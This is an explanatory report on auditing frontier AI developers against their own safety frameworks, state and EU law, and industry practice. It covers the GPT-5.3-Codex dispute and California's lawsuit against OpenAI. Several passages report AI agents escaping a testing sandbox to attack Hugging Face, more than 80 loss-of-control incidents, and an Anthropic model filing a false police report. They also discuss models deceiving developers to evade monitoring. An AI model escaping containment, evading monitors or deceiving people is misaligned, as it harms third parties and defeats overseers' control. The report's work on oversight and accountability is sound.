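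Structural sources, such as organisation charts and board minutes, show how a company intends to govern itself. Procedural sources, such as internal reports and approval emails, show whether the promised steps exist. A reviewer needs operational sources, such as interviews and sitting in on meetings, for evidence that people follow those steps. Technical sources include system logs and the reviewer's own tests. A reviewer who saw only the charts and minutes could confirm that a company has a safety committee, but not that anyone reports problems to it.

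The timing of an audit affects how staff behave as well as what the audit costs. Staff may follow the safety policy more closely as an annual review approaches and less closely afterwards. A review before each major release would make them follow it more closely when it matters most, but it could also delay the release, so companies are likely to resist it.

A company that chose the minimalist option in every row would let accountants read its charts and minutes, announce that a review had happened, and delay nothing, regardless of what the accountants found. Homewood and colleagues concede that such an announcement gives outsiders minimal assurance, but they see it as a realistic start. Even their stronger options let the company decide which of the reviewer's findings it agrees with before it delays anything. That seems generous, since the company may dispute the findings that are expensive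 to address.

The main expected benefit of these audits is better compliance. In research from other fields, employees improved their performance when they expected an audit, and some told reviewers about problems they had kept from senior management. Boards also learn whether staff are carrying out the policy. Rival developers benefit too, because some set their acceptable level of risk partly by what competitors do.

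A review also requires the company to pay fees, spend management time and show outsiders material they could leak. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public firms between 2000 and 2020. A reviewer may also wrongly clear a company, or employees may withhold information because they fear for their jobs or pay. The paper recommends private interviews and whistleblower protection, which should help, but most of its evidence on benefits and drawbacks comes from industries other than AI.

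### From clause to finding

The reviewer begins by listing the commitments in the framework and deciding what would count as keeping each one. The method that takes the least work is to grade every clause as written. Outsiders can follow this easily, but two reviewers may grade a loosely worded clause differently.

A more reliable method is to translate each commitment into controls, which are specific measures that a reviewer can confirm exist. In one example from Homewood and colleagues, the objective is to keep a safety case accurate after the company deploys the model. The controls include two named staff who monitor the safety case, a quarterly review of threats and a meeting after each release. The reviewer then tests a random selection of controls. The company or a firm it hires normally writes the controls, so the reviewer should also ask whether they are enough to fulfil the original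 commitment. For example, a company could name two monitors without ensuring that they ever read the safety case.

A third approach grades how mature a company's processes are, on a five-level scale from "reactive" to "optimized". Homewood and colleagues think this probably goes beyond a compliance review, which needs only the level that counts as compliance.

Real frameworks contain very different kinds of clauses. The examples below come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version effective 8 July), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and Google DeepMind's framework as Charnock and colleagues quote it.

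| Developer and clause | Required action | Evidence | Possible finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: a Risk Report "every 3-6 months" | Publish within six months of the previous report | Publication dates | Kept or broken |
| Anthropic: unredacted Risk Reports for "at least 200" employees | Give that many people the full report | Distribution list and access records | Kept or broken |
| Anthropic: extra approval if a comparison with rivals' risks plays "a major role" in a decision to proceed | Get explicit approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governing body | The argument in the report, and dated minutes | Depends first on what "major" means |
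| OpenAI: automated capability tests for every covered model before deployment | Run the tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders | Test logs, the results report, the release date | Kept or broken |
| OpenAI: outside capability tests "when available and feasible" | None, unless OpenAI decides that the model warrants deeper testing | Any record of that decision, and contacts with testers | Whether someone decided, and on what grounds |
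| Google DeepMind: external evaluations "as appropriate" | None fixed in advance | Any record of the decision | Whether someone decided, and on what grounds |

Clauses with dates and numbers are the easiest to check, but they aren't necessarily the most important. A reviewer could confirm in an afternoon that a Risk Report came out on time. Judging whether the report is "direct, candid, and informative", as Anthropic intends, would take far longer, and people might still disagree.

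Anthropic promises a third-party review, roughly once a year, of whether it has followed the main procedural commitments in its safety policy. The review focuses on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the company could pass with a Risk Report that was on time and properly approved but badly underestimated the danger. The clause doesn't commit Anthropic to publishing the result.

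A separate clause covers outside review of the reasoning in Risk Reports, and Anthropic intends the reviewer's findings to be public. This review is required only if the Trust asks for it, or if the report is significantly redacted and covers a model that crosses the threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed that threshold.

### Clauses that leave the decision to the company

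The qualifiers on outside testing give the companies more leeway in context than they seem to in isolation. OpenAI's applies only after the company has decided that a deployment warrants deeper testing. In Anthropic's policy, "as appropriate" appears in a list of what a Risk Report will document, so the policy commits the company to documenting evaluations, including any by outsiders, but doesn't clearly commit it to commissioning outside ones.

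If one of these companies released a model without an outside test, an auditor couldn't call that a breach of these clauses. But recording it as "compliant" would mislead readers, because they would assume the company had done something to comply. The auditor could more accurately record that the clause required no outside test in this case, then add whatever they could establish about the decision.

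Auditors can often establish who made the decision, when, and for what reasons, and whether those reasons were true. If OpenAI recorded in March that no qualified tester was available, and a qualified tester had offered its services in February, the auditor can report that the stated reason was false. Whether outside testing was "appropriate" is harder to check than whether a tester was "available", but a pattern may still be informative. A developer that sent five models to outside testers but withheld the sixth and most capable one should have an explanation on file. If nobody recorded a decision, the auditor can report finding no evidence that the company considered outside testing.

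A firm rule can also leave the company discretion over when it applies. OpenAI's framework has two thresholds for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical. If a model has Critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. This is one of the strictest clauses in any of these documents, but OpenAI decides when a model has reached the threshold.

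OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September 2026 that the company's Astra model had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI had warned in August that this might happen. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company paused some training and much of its Astra-related research that month. To judge compliance, an auditor would need to know when OpenAI first had good evidence that Astra was Critical, when it specified the safeguards, and what work continued in between. The auditor would also have to decide whether pausing some of the work counts as halting development.

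Homewood and colleagues propose replacing optional clauses with if-then commitments. For example, an earlier Anthropic policy said that the company "may" ask outside experts for their views before a final decision. The policy could instead have listed the conditions under which the company would ask them. Companies dislike such commitments because they can't foresee every case, but an if-then clause can include an exception for emergencies, as long as someone must record the reason for using it.

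### Which version of the policy applies

Anthropic's policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, and a review of its conduct in 2026 has to apply at least six of them. It is fair to judge each action by the version in force that day. For example, Anthropic had to share unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who held regular clearance until 7 July 2026, and with at least 200 employees from 8 July. If more than 250 staff held that clearance, sending a report to only 250 of them would have broken the rule on 7 July but met it on 8 July.

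This rule also prevents a company from erasing a breach by amending the policy. Anthropic's (2026) online history of its policy lists the company's own lapses from the first year, including finishing a set of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. The next version extended the interval to six months. Anthropic gave the sensible reason that rushing made the tests worse, but someone who compared its conduct only with the new text would have found nothing wrong.

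Auditors may also have to choose which document to check conduct against. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit emerging legal requirements, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* gave initial guidelines for safety documentation while the company was still working on a framework to codify them. An auditor could check whether OpenAI follows the guidelines, but reporting a departure from them as a broken commitment would be premature.

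A commitment is hardest to audit when the company has removed it. Until Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, the policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. The new policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. It argues that if it paused while less careful companies carried on, those companies would set the pace of development, and the world could end up less safe. It acknowledges that this scenario hasn't happened yet.

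Anthropic still makes some conditional promises. If it has a model that crosses the automation threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The new policy also introduced Risk Reports and a published roadmap of safety goals, but Anthropic says the goals are "not hard commitments".

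An auditor can check whether Anthropic kept the abandoned commitment until 24 February and whether it followed its own procedure for changing the policy. The current procedure requires the board to approve changes in consultation with the Trust, and requires Anthropic to publish the new text by the day it takes effect. The auditor can also check whether Anthropic told readers plainly what it had dropped. The February entry in the policy's change log calls the update a comprehensive rewrite and refers readers elsewhere for details, though the introduction does describe the main change. Timing also matters, because a company that removes a rule it would soon have broken deserves closer scrutiny than one that removes a rule that wasn't constraining it.

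From 24 February, the auditor can't report a breach of the old commitment, even if the company does what it once promised not to do. The critic thezvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. An auditor reviewing compliance can't record that complaint if the company followed the proper procedure for the change.

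GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* takes a milder view. GovAI, a research centre that includes several of the compliance paper's authors, thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. It also worries that other developers will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Auditors now have more procedures to check at Anthropic, but no longer have an unconditional promise about the level of risk. An audit report should therefore list the commitments the company has removed since the last report, so that readers don't assume two clean results mean the same thing.

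### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026. In the system card, OpenAI said this was the first launch it was treating as High in cybersecurity, although it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks companies' safety policies, then accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that its own framework required, and said this also breached California's AI safety law (Fortune, 2026).

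The disputed passage is a table row in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that covers models with High cyber capability. One column lists safeguards, including some against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", meaning measures to stop the model from deceiving the company or sabotaging its work. Another column lists the risks, including an increase in cyberattacks and the danger that a model could get around OpenAI's monitoring and containment. The framework ties this loss of control to models that also have long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

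The Midas Project argues that a High cyber rating triggers every safeguard listed for it, because the list makes no exception for models without long-range autonomy. OpenAI replied that misalignment safeguards are necessary only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Fortune reported that OpenAI also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report released with the model.

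The Midas Project has the stronger case on the wording, since the condition appears only in the description of the risk, but OpenAI's reading explains why the table mentions autonomy at all. The ambiguity was visible long before the dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary written when this version was new, listed misalignment safeguards as "probably" one of the consequences of a High cyber rating.

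A clarification published alongside the release can't show what the rule meant before then. An auditor should look for older evidence, such as drafts of the framework from 2025, instructions to staff or minutes of the Safety Advisory Group. If OpenAI's staff had written down the narrower reading a year earlier, it would be much more credible than if they first used it in the week of the launch.

Each reading also depends on facts that outsiders couldn't see. If the Midas Project is right about the text, the auditor must still check whether OpenAI's staff were using the model internally on a large scale. If OpenAI is right, the auditor must see how it decided that the model lacked long-range autonomy. That conclusion isn't obvious, because the system card described the model as able to take on long-running tasks involving research and complex execution. The measures listed in OpenAI's *Cyber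 Safety*, such as training the model to refuse malicious requests and rerouting suspicious traffic to a weaker model, mainly guard against malicious users and wouldn't resolve the dispute.

A careful auditor would report a result for each reading and recommend that OpenAI rewrite the row. The auditor should not let the company's own interpretation decide the result. Under Anthropic's policy, for example, one of the company's officers makes judgement calls on interpretation. Somebody has to do that from day to day, but if an auditor always deferred to that officer, the company would win every dispute about what its rules mean. Courts sometimes read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, and auditors could adopt a similar rule for safety frameworks.

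### A true statement and a broken policy

Suppose an auditor has confirmed every part of the hypothetical company's statement, including the 99% refusal rate and the safety committee's approval. Suppose also that the company's policy requires outside experts to attack the safeguards for two weeks and the chief executive to approve the release after hearing from the committee.

If company staff ran a fixed list of requests and nobody asked the chief executive to approve the release, the statement is true, but the company has broken its policy twice. The auditor would find this by looking for things the statement doesn't mention, such as a contract with outside testers or a dated approval from the chief executive. Minutes showing that the chief executive attended the committee's meeting wouldn't be enough, because someone can attend without approving the release.

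Who approves a release would matter at real companies too. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations, which leadership can accept or reject. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. A company's claim that its safety committee approved a release would not by itself show compliance with either framework.

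A company can also make a false claim without breaking its policy. This would happen if it ran exactly the test the policy requires but miscounted the refusals, provided the policy set no minimum score. An audit report therefore needs separate verdicts on the claim and on compliance with the policy.

### Whether compliance reviews reward weak policies

A company can make a compliance review easier to pass by promising less. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that developers write the standards that others grade them against, and that those standards are largely inadequate. Homewood and colleagues acknowledge that reviews of very vague commitments could become box-ticking exercises. Anthropic's experience with its first policy suggests a similar problem, since one lesson it drew from its lapses was that its policies needed more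 flexibility.

Suppose one developer makes 40 firm commitments and keeps 36 of them. Another makes ten commitments, eight of them qualified by "as appropriate", and keeps the two firm ones. If the reviewer counts the eight qualified commitments as kept, the first developer scores 90% and the second 100%. Scoring this way would encourage developers to write vaguer commitments.

The best reply is that reviewers can publish the result for each clause and count the discretionary ones separately, instead of scoring companies this way. Readers would then see that one company kept 36 of 40 firm commitments and that the other had made only two. Homewood and colleagues also suggest requiring reviewers to point out commitments that need sharper wording, so that a vague policy leads to a list of criticisms instead of a clean result. A separate assessment can cover whether the policy is good enough,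 which is outside the purpose of a compliance review.

This reply works only if the public can see the detailed results. Under the minimalist option, outsiders learn only that a review took place, and under the more ambitious one they also learn the overall result. In either case, a company with a weak policy could advertise its review just as a company that had promised far more could. Critics are therefore right to distrust a bare announcement of compliance, but they have much less reason to distrust a published list of clauses and findings, because anyone reading it can see how little a company has promised.

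## Checking compliance with the law

Until recently, a frontier developer that broke its own safety framework risked little more than criticism. Some laws now require the largest developers to publish and follow such a framework, so an auditor who finds a broken commitment may also have found evidence of a legal violation.

Most of these laws, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, set duties that an auditor could check but don't require companies to hire one. Illinois's SB 315 requires an annual independent audit. The EU's AI Act doesn't, but companies that sign the accompanying code of practice commit to having outsiders test their models.

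| Law | Who has duties | Main duties | Outside examination | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations of training compute | Evaluate models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep models secure | None in the Act's own list of duties; outside model evaluations for companies that sign the code | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 |
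| California SB 53 | Mainly developers with a model above 10^26 operations and annual revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models and on serious incidents | None, but the company must disclose how far outsiders took part in its assessments | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | None | From 1 January 2027 |
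| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, the use of third parties | Annual independent audit | Audits from 2028 |

### Duties without an audit in California and New York

Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) describes SB 53 as the first US law to regulate developers of frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety and testing obligations on developers of large models. An earlier draft of SB 53 required independent audits, but the legislature removed that requirement before passing the bill.

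An auditor must first establish whether the law applies. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations (single calculations). Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The revenue is in the accounts, but the operation count, which includes any later fine-tuning of the model, comes from the company's own records.

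A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework covering ten topics. These include how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased model weights, uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and manages the risks of using its models internally. For each new model, it must also publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by reporting that.

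Developers give some information only to the state of California. Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, every three months unless they propose another reasonable schedule. Frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it.

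SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. A loss of control counts only if somebody is killed or injured. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face apparently injured nobody, so OpenAI's duty to report it under SB 53 would depend mainly on whether its agents had deceived the company in that way. An auditor could establish what the agents did and when OpenAI found out, but lawyers could still argue about whether those facts meet the definition.

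Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI wanted the law to require more than reports. The company proposed mandatory monitoring of models during training and evaluation, to catch events such as a model breaking into a computer system, and stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. SB 53 imposes no general duty of this kind, so an auditor applying it can fault a company for poor monitoring of its training runs only if the company promised better monitoring in its framework.

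The final version of New York's RAISE Act largely follows the Californian model. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has happened, and the act creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If a company operating in both states reported an incident ten days after determining that it had happened, it would miss New York's deadline by a week but still meet California's ordinary one.

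### The European rule on outside evaluators

The AI Act applies to companies that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Act sets no minimum revenue.

Article 55 requires providers of such models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, to assess and mitigate systemic risks, to report serious incidents without undue delay, and to keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure. These duties will be harder to audit than most of California's. Under SB 53, an auditor can often compare what the company did with what it wrote, but an auditor needs an outside standard to decide whether security is "adequate" under Article 55.

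The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, supplies some of that detail. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign has to show the European Commission by other adequate means that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused.

Appendix 3.5 of the code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" (quoted by Charnock and colleagues). To qualify, evaluators must have expertise in the particular risk, experience of testing models and suitable information security, and they must agree to protect confidential information they receive.

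The rule has two exceptions. Under one, a signatory doesn't need outside evaluators for a given risk if its model is at least about as safe as a reference model whose risks are well understood. The code's conditions include that the new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks and has no known differences likely to increase the risk. An auditor should check those scores carefully, because a test that underestimates the new model's capabilities could excuse the company from outside testing.

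The other exception covers a signatory that looked for qualified evaluators and couldn't appoint any. It must have started looking early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is much easier to audit than OpenAI's qualifier, "when available and feasible", because the auditor can find out when the call opened, who answered and why the company turned them down. A search that began with a call three weeks before a launch, for example, would be hard to describe as early.

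Signatories report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and include any reports from outside evaluators. The Commission can also demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum for a company with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million, so a European fine could be far larger than a single Californian one. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025 and the Commission's enforcement powers a year later, but providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the duties took effect.

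An evaluation under Appendix 3.5 can satisfy the code without anyone auditing the company. For example, biologists who spend a month trying to get past a model's safeguards may learn a lot about the model without learning whether the company reported an incident on time.

### The annual audit in Illinois

Illinois does require an audit of the company. According to Charnock and colleagues, SB 315 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that includes their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against those risks. A separate clause in the same section requires them to retain a third party every year for "an independent audit of compliance" with that section. The first audits are due in 2028.

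The two clauses involve outsiders in different ways. If the company's framework didn't mention outside assessment, the auditor should report a failure even if outsiders had tested every model. A framework that candidly explained that the company rarely uses outsiders might cover the topic well enough to pass, because the auditor would be checking compliance with the section, not whether the company's approach is wise.

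Even so, the requirement removes one of the main weaknesses of the voluntary reviews that Homewood and colleagues describe, in which a company can choose the lightest option or skip a difficult year. It doesn't remove the conflict of interest that arises because the developer must "retain", and so still hires, its own auditor.

The 2028 start gives companies time to set up their record-keeping. They will need that time, because an auditor can't reconstruct a release decision if nobody took minutes.

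### Bills and a voluntary accord

Two California bills introduced in 2025 concern those who would audit or certify AI systems. SB 813 proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI systems, and that certification give developers a defence in some lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed requiring AI auditors to enrol in a state register before carrying out certain audits, and creating a way to report auditors' misconduct. As introduced, neither bill would have required frontier developers to undergo an audit.

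A bill, such as the federal FRONTIER Act, isn't a legal criterion until the legislature enacts it and it takes effect. An auditor may take ideas from a bill's text, but a report that listed a company's "breaches" of the bill would mislead readers.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is even further from being law. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. NDTV Profit reported that Trump described it as "morally binding". If a company that signed it never appoints an auditor, an audit report can record that the company hasn't done what it agreed to do, but not that it broke the law.

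Promises under the accord can still matter legally. If the same company announced that it had appointed an external auditor when it hadn't, the announcement could break ordinary laws against misleading the public.

### How a broken policy becomes a legal breach

A company's safety framework normally has no more legal force than its other published intentions. SB 53 changes this by requiring large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Each developer still writes its own commitments, but the attorney general can seek penalties if the developer breaks them.

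Under SB 53, a company breaks the law if it fails to follow the safety framework it publishes, whether or not it says anything false. If the law required only publication, a company could post an excellent framework and legally ignore it, as long as it didn't lie about what it was doing.

SB 53 also prohibits a company from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk, or whether it follows its framework. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. This exemption doesn't apply to the separate duty to comply with the framework.

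The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows why that could matter. OpenAI told Fortune that it had relied on proxy evaluations and its internal experts' judgement to conclude that the model lacked long-range autonomy, and it has acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure such autonomy. If a court decided, as the Midas Project argues, that the framework required the disputed safeguards, OpenAI's good faith might protect it from liability for its public statements about compliance. Good faith alone wouldn't excuse the missing safeguards, but the court might set a lower penalty because the amount depends on the violation's severity.

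In September 2026, the Midas Project also alleged that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). This allegation should be easier to settle than the argument about autonomy. An auditor would find the commitment, check whether it applied to the model and look for the assessment. If OpenAI had done the assessment but kept it private, it could still have broken its commitment to publish it.

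The auditor also has to work out which document has legal force. OpenAI, for example, has both a Preparedness Framework and a Frontier Governance Framework. If a company designates one document as its framework under SB 53 and makes more ambitious promises in another, breaking those promises isn't automatically a breach of the duty to comply. That depends largely on whether the designated framework incorporates the other document. An auditor should settle this before looking at any evidence, because once the company knows what the evidence shows, it will prefer the interpretation under which it complied.

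The penalties give companies another reason to promise less. A developer that commits to two weeks of outside testing risks a penalty of up to $1 million if it stops after ten days, but it would probably risk nothing if it had committed only to "appropriate" testing. SB 53 limits this problem a little by requiring the framework to address all ten topics and requiring a company that materially changes it to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Critics can then see if a company has weakened its commitments, but the law mostly leaves companies free to weaken them.

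### The hypothetical statement under SB 53

Suppose, as before, that the hypothetical company's policy required the chief executive's approval and an outside attack on the safeguards, and that neither happened. Assume also that the company is a large frontier developer, the model is above the compute threshold, and this policy is the company's framework under SB 53.

The two omissions then probably violate the duty to comply. An auditor can support that conclusion with the framework in force on the release date, the company's contracts with testers and its approval records. If a court treated the omissions as two violations, the maximum penalty would be $2 million. The court might instead treat them as a single failure to follow the release procedure, and an auditor has no authority to decide which interpretation applies.

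SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Expert-level help with a biological weapon is one of those kinds, so the published statement probably concerns catastrophic risk if the test requests were about weapons. If the requests were mostly about unsafe work in a school laboratory, the statement might not.

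Suppose first that the 99% figure is accurate. The statement could still be misleading, because a reader might assume from the committee's approval that the company had completed its whole release procedure. But a lawyer for the company would point out that the statement doesn't claim this. The state would have a much easier case if the company had also written that it "released the model in accordance with our framework".

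Now suppose the log shows 985 refusals out of 1,000, so the correct figure is 98.5%. The statement is false, but the law prohibits it only if the error is material, and the exception might protect an honest and reasonable mistake. An auditor could look for an email pointing out the error before publication, because such an email would badly damage a defence of good faith.

The company's report on the new model must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in its assessments. Omitting this may be a further violation. A truthful statement that no outsiders took part meets the disclosure duty, but it also gives the attorney general good evidence that the company broke its framework.

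### What an auditor can decide

An auditor can settle most questions of fact, such as whether a test took place, what the log recorded and when the company published a report. With legal advice, the auditor can also give an opinion on whether those facts meet a requirement. For example, the auditor can properly report, "We found no outside test, and in our view the framework required one." The auditor should not declare that the company violated SB 53 and owes $1 million, because a court decides that after hearing the company's defence.

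The remaining legal questions tend to involve disputed wording and degrees of seriousness, such as what counts as material, reasonable or adequate. In a new area of law, an auditor has few past judgments to follow. Two competent auditors could read the same framework differently, and neither reading would bind the company. Only a court or regulator can impose a penalty or order the company to change its practices.

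An auditor normally sees only what a contract or statute allows, while a court can order a reluctant party to produce documents. Regulators need technical staff to use such powers. Jenner & Block report that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's AI laws.

A clean audit doesn't give a company immunity from a lawsuit under SB 53. The auditor may have missed something, or the attorney general may read the law more strictly than the auditor did. An unfavourable audit can also harm the company, since the other side in a lawsuit may demand to see it. Charnock and colleagues note that developers may fear the legal risks of letting assessors find improprieties, and they recommend agreeing in advance on how to handle legally required disclosures. A company could use this fear as an excuse to avoid audits,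 which is a good argument for requiring them.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack and related incidents. The heading of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws, neither specific to AI: the state's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance provision. The heading doesn't cite SB 53, but the Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" business practices, which lets a plaintiff rely on breaches of other statutes.

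The state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. According to the state, OpenAI said that it monitored its models robustly, that it tested them in sandboxes, closed environments strong enough to stop them from escaping and causing harm, and that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. The state alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escaped agents in the weeks before the attack, and that, by its own account, OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

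The state also objects to the conduct itself, accusing OpenAI of deliberately removing protections from models during experiments, continuing despite evidence that its containment was inadequate, and failing to follow its own internal policies. Testers often need to see what a model can do without safeguards, so removing them for a test isn't suspicious in itself. But it makes the strength of the sandbox much more important.

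The state makes these allegations on "information and belief", a legal phrase for things a party believes but may not know first-hand. An auditor could investigate many of them, but would have to leave part of each to the court.

| Allegation | Facts an auditor could establish | Question for the court |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI misled the public about its monitoring | What it said and when, what the monitors covered, which warnings they raised | Were the statements likely to deceive people? |
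| It tested dangerous models in a weak sandbox | The sandbox's design, earlier escapes, what staff knew about them | Was this an unfair practice or a public nuisance? |
| It broke its internal policies | The policies in force at the time, and what staff did | Does the breach make OpenAI liable under either law? |
| It obstructed the state's investigation | What the state requested and what OpenAI supplied | Did OpenAI meet its legal obligation to answer? |

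The case about OpenAI's statements may be easier to win under the Unfair Competition Law than under SB 53. Courts generally ask whether a statement was likely to deceive the public, and the state doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive. The nuisance claim doesn't depend on any statement. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains the state's argument that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. A company could lose on that claim even if it had fully followed its safety framework.

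The complaint says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and Bonta has called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK points out that these are cases the company reported, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. An auditor would want OpenAI's definition of losing control before comparing its count with another company's. A developer with better monitoring would probably find more incidents, and it would be unfortunate if the lawsuit led companies to monitor less closely.

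The state wants OpenAI to change its practices, give up profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 per defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalty would be only $400,000. It could be much larger if the court counted differently, for example by the number of people a statement misled. A court order on how OpenAI tests its models could well matter more to the company than the penalties.

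OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the state seemed to be singling the company out for a problem that all the leading AI laboratories have found. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published and to its stronger safeguards (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies stonewalling the investigation. The company says it briefed the attorney general's office several times and has found no other incident as severe.

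The point about other laboratories has some force. Days before the state sued, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) named Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX companies as well as OpenAI. It cites an Anthropic model that submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police. But evidence that rivals have the same problem doesn't show that OpenAI's statements about its monitoring were accurate. Private groups suing under this law must also show that they lost money or property because of the practice, while the attorney general need not.

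The independent reports only partly support OpenAI's claim to openness. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at the company investigating the attack. Charnock and colleagues report that they couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and that they had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis. The state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

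Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that the suit could produce a fuller account of what happened through discovery, when each side can demand evidence from the other. Myrow adds that this depends on the parties not settling before trial.

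## Checking against good practice in the industry

A frontier developer can keep every promise in its safety framework by promising very little, which is legal where the law sets no minimum. In February 2025, xAI published a draft framework with specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Its Grok 4 model, released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored twelve companies' frameworks, reports that the final version, published in August, omitted those thresholds. An auditor who compared Grok 4 only with the final version would have had no threshold to apply.

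Auditors therefore need a third criterion, good practice, which is what competent developers and testers do whether or not the company being audited has promised to do it. But the company can object that it never agreed to that standard.

### What makes a practice usable as a standard

An auditor looking for good practice can start with what most companies already do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies and finds that they share elements such as a testing schedule, some form of internal and external oversight, and a procedure for updating the policy. Practices also spread as companies imitate one another. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* credits the company's first policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar ones.

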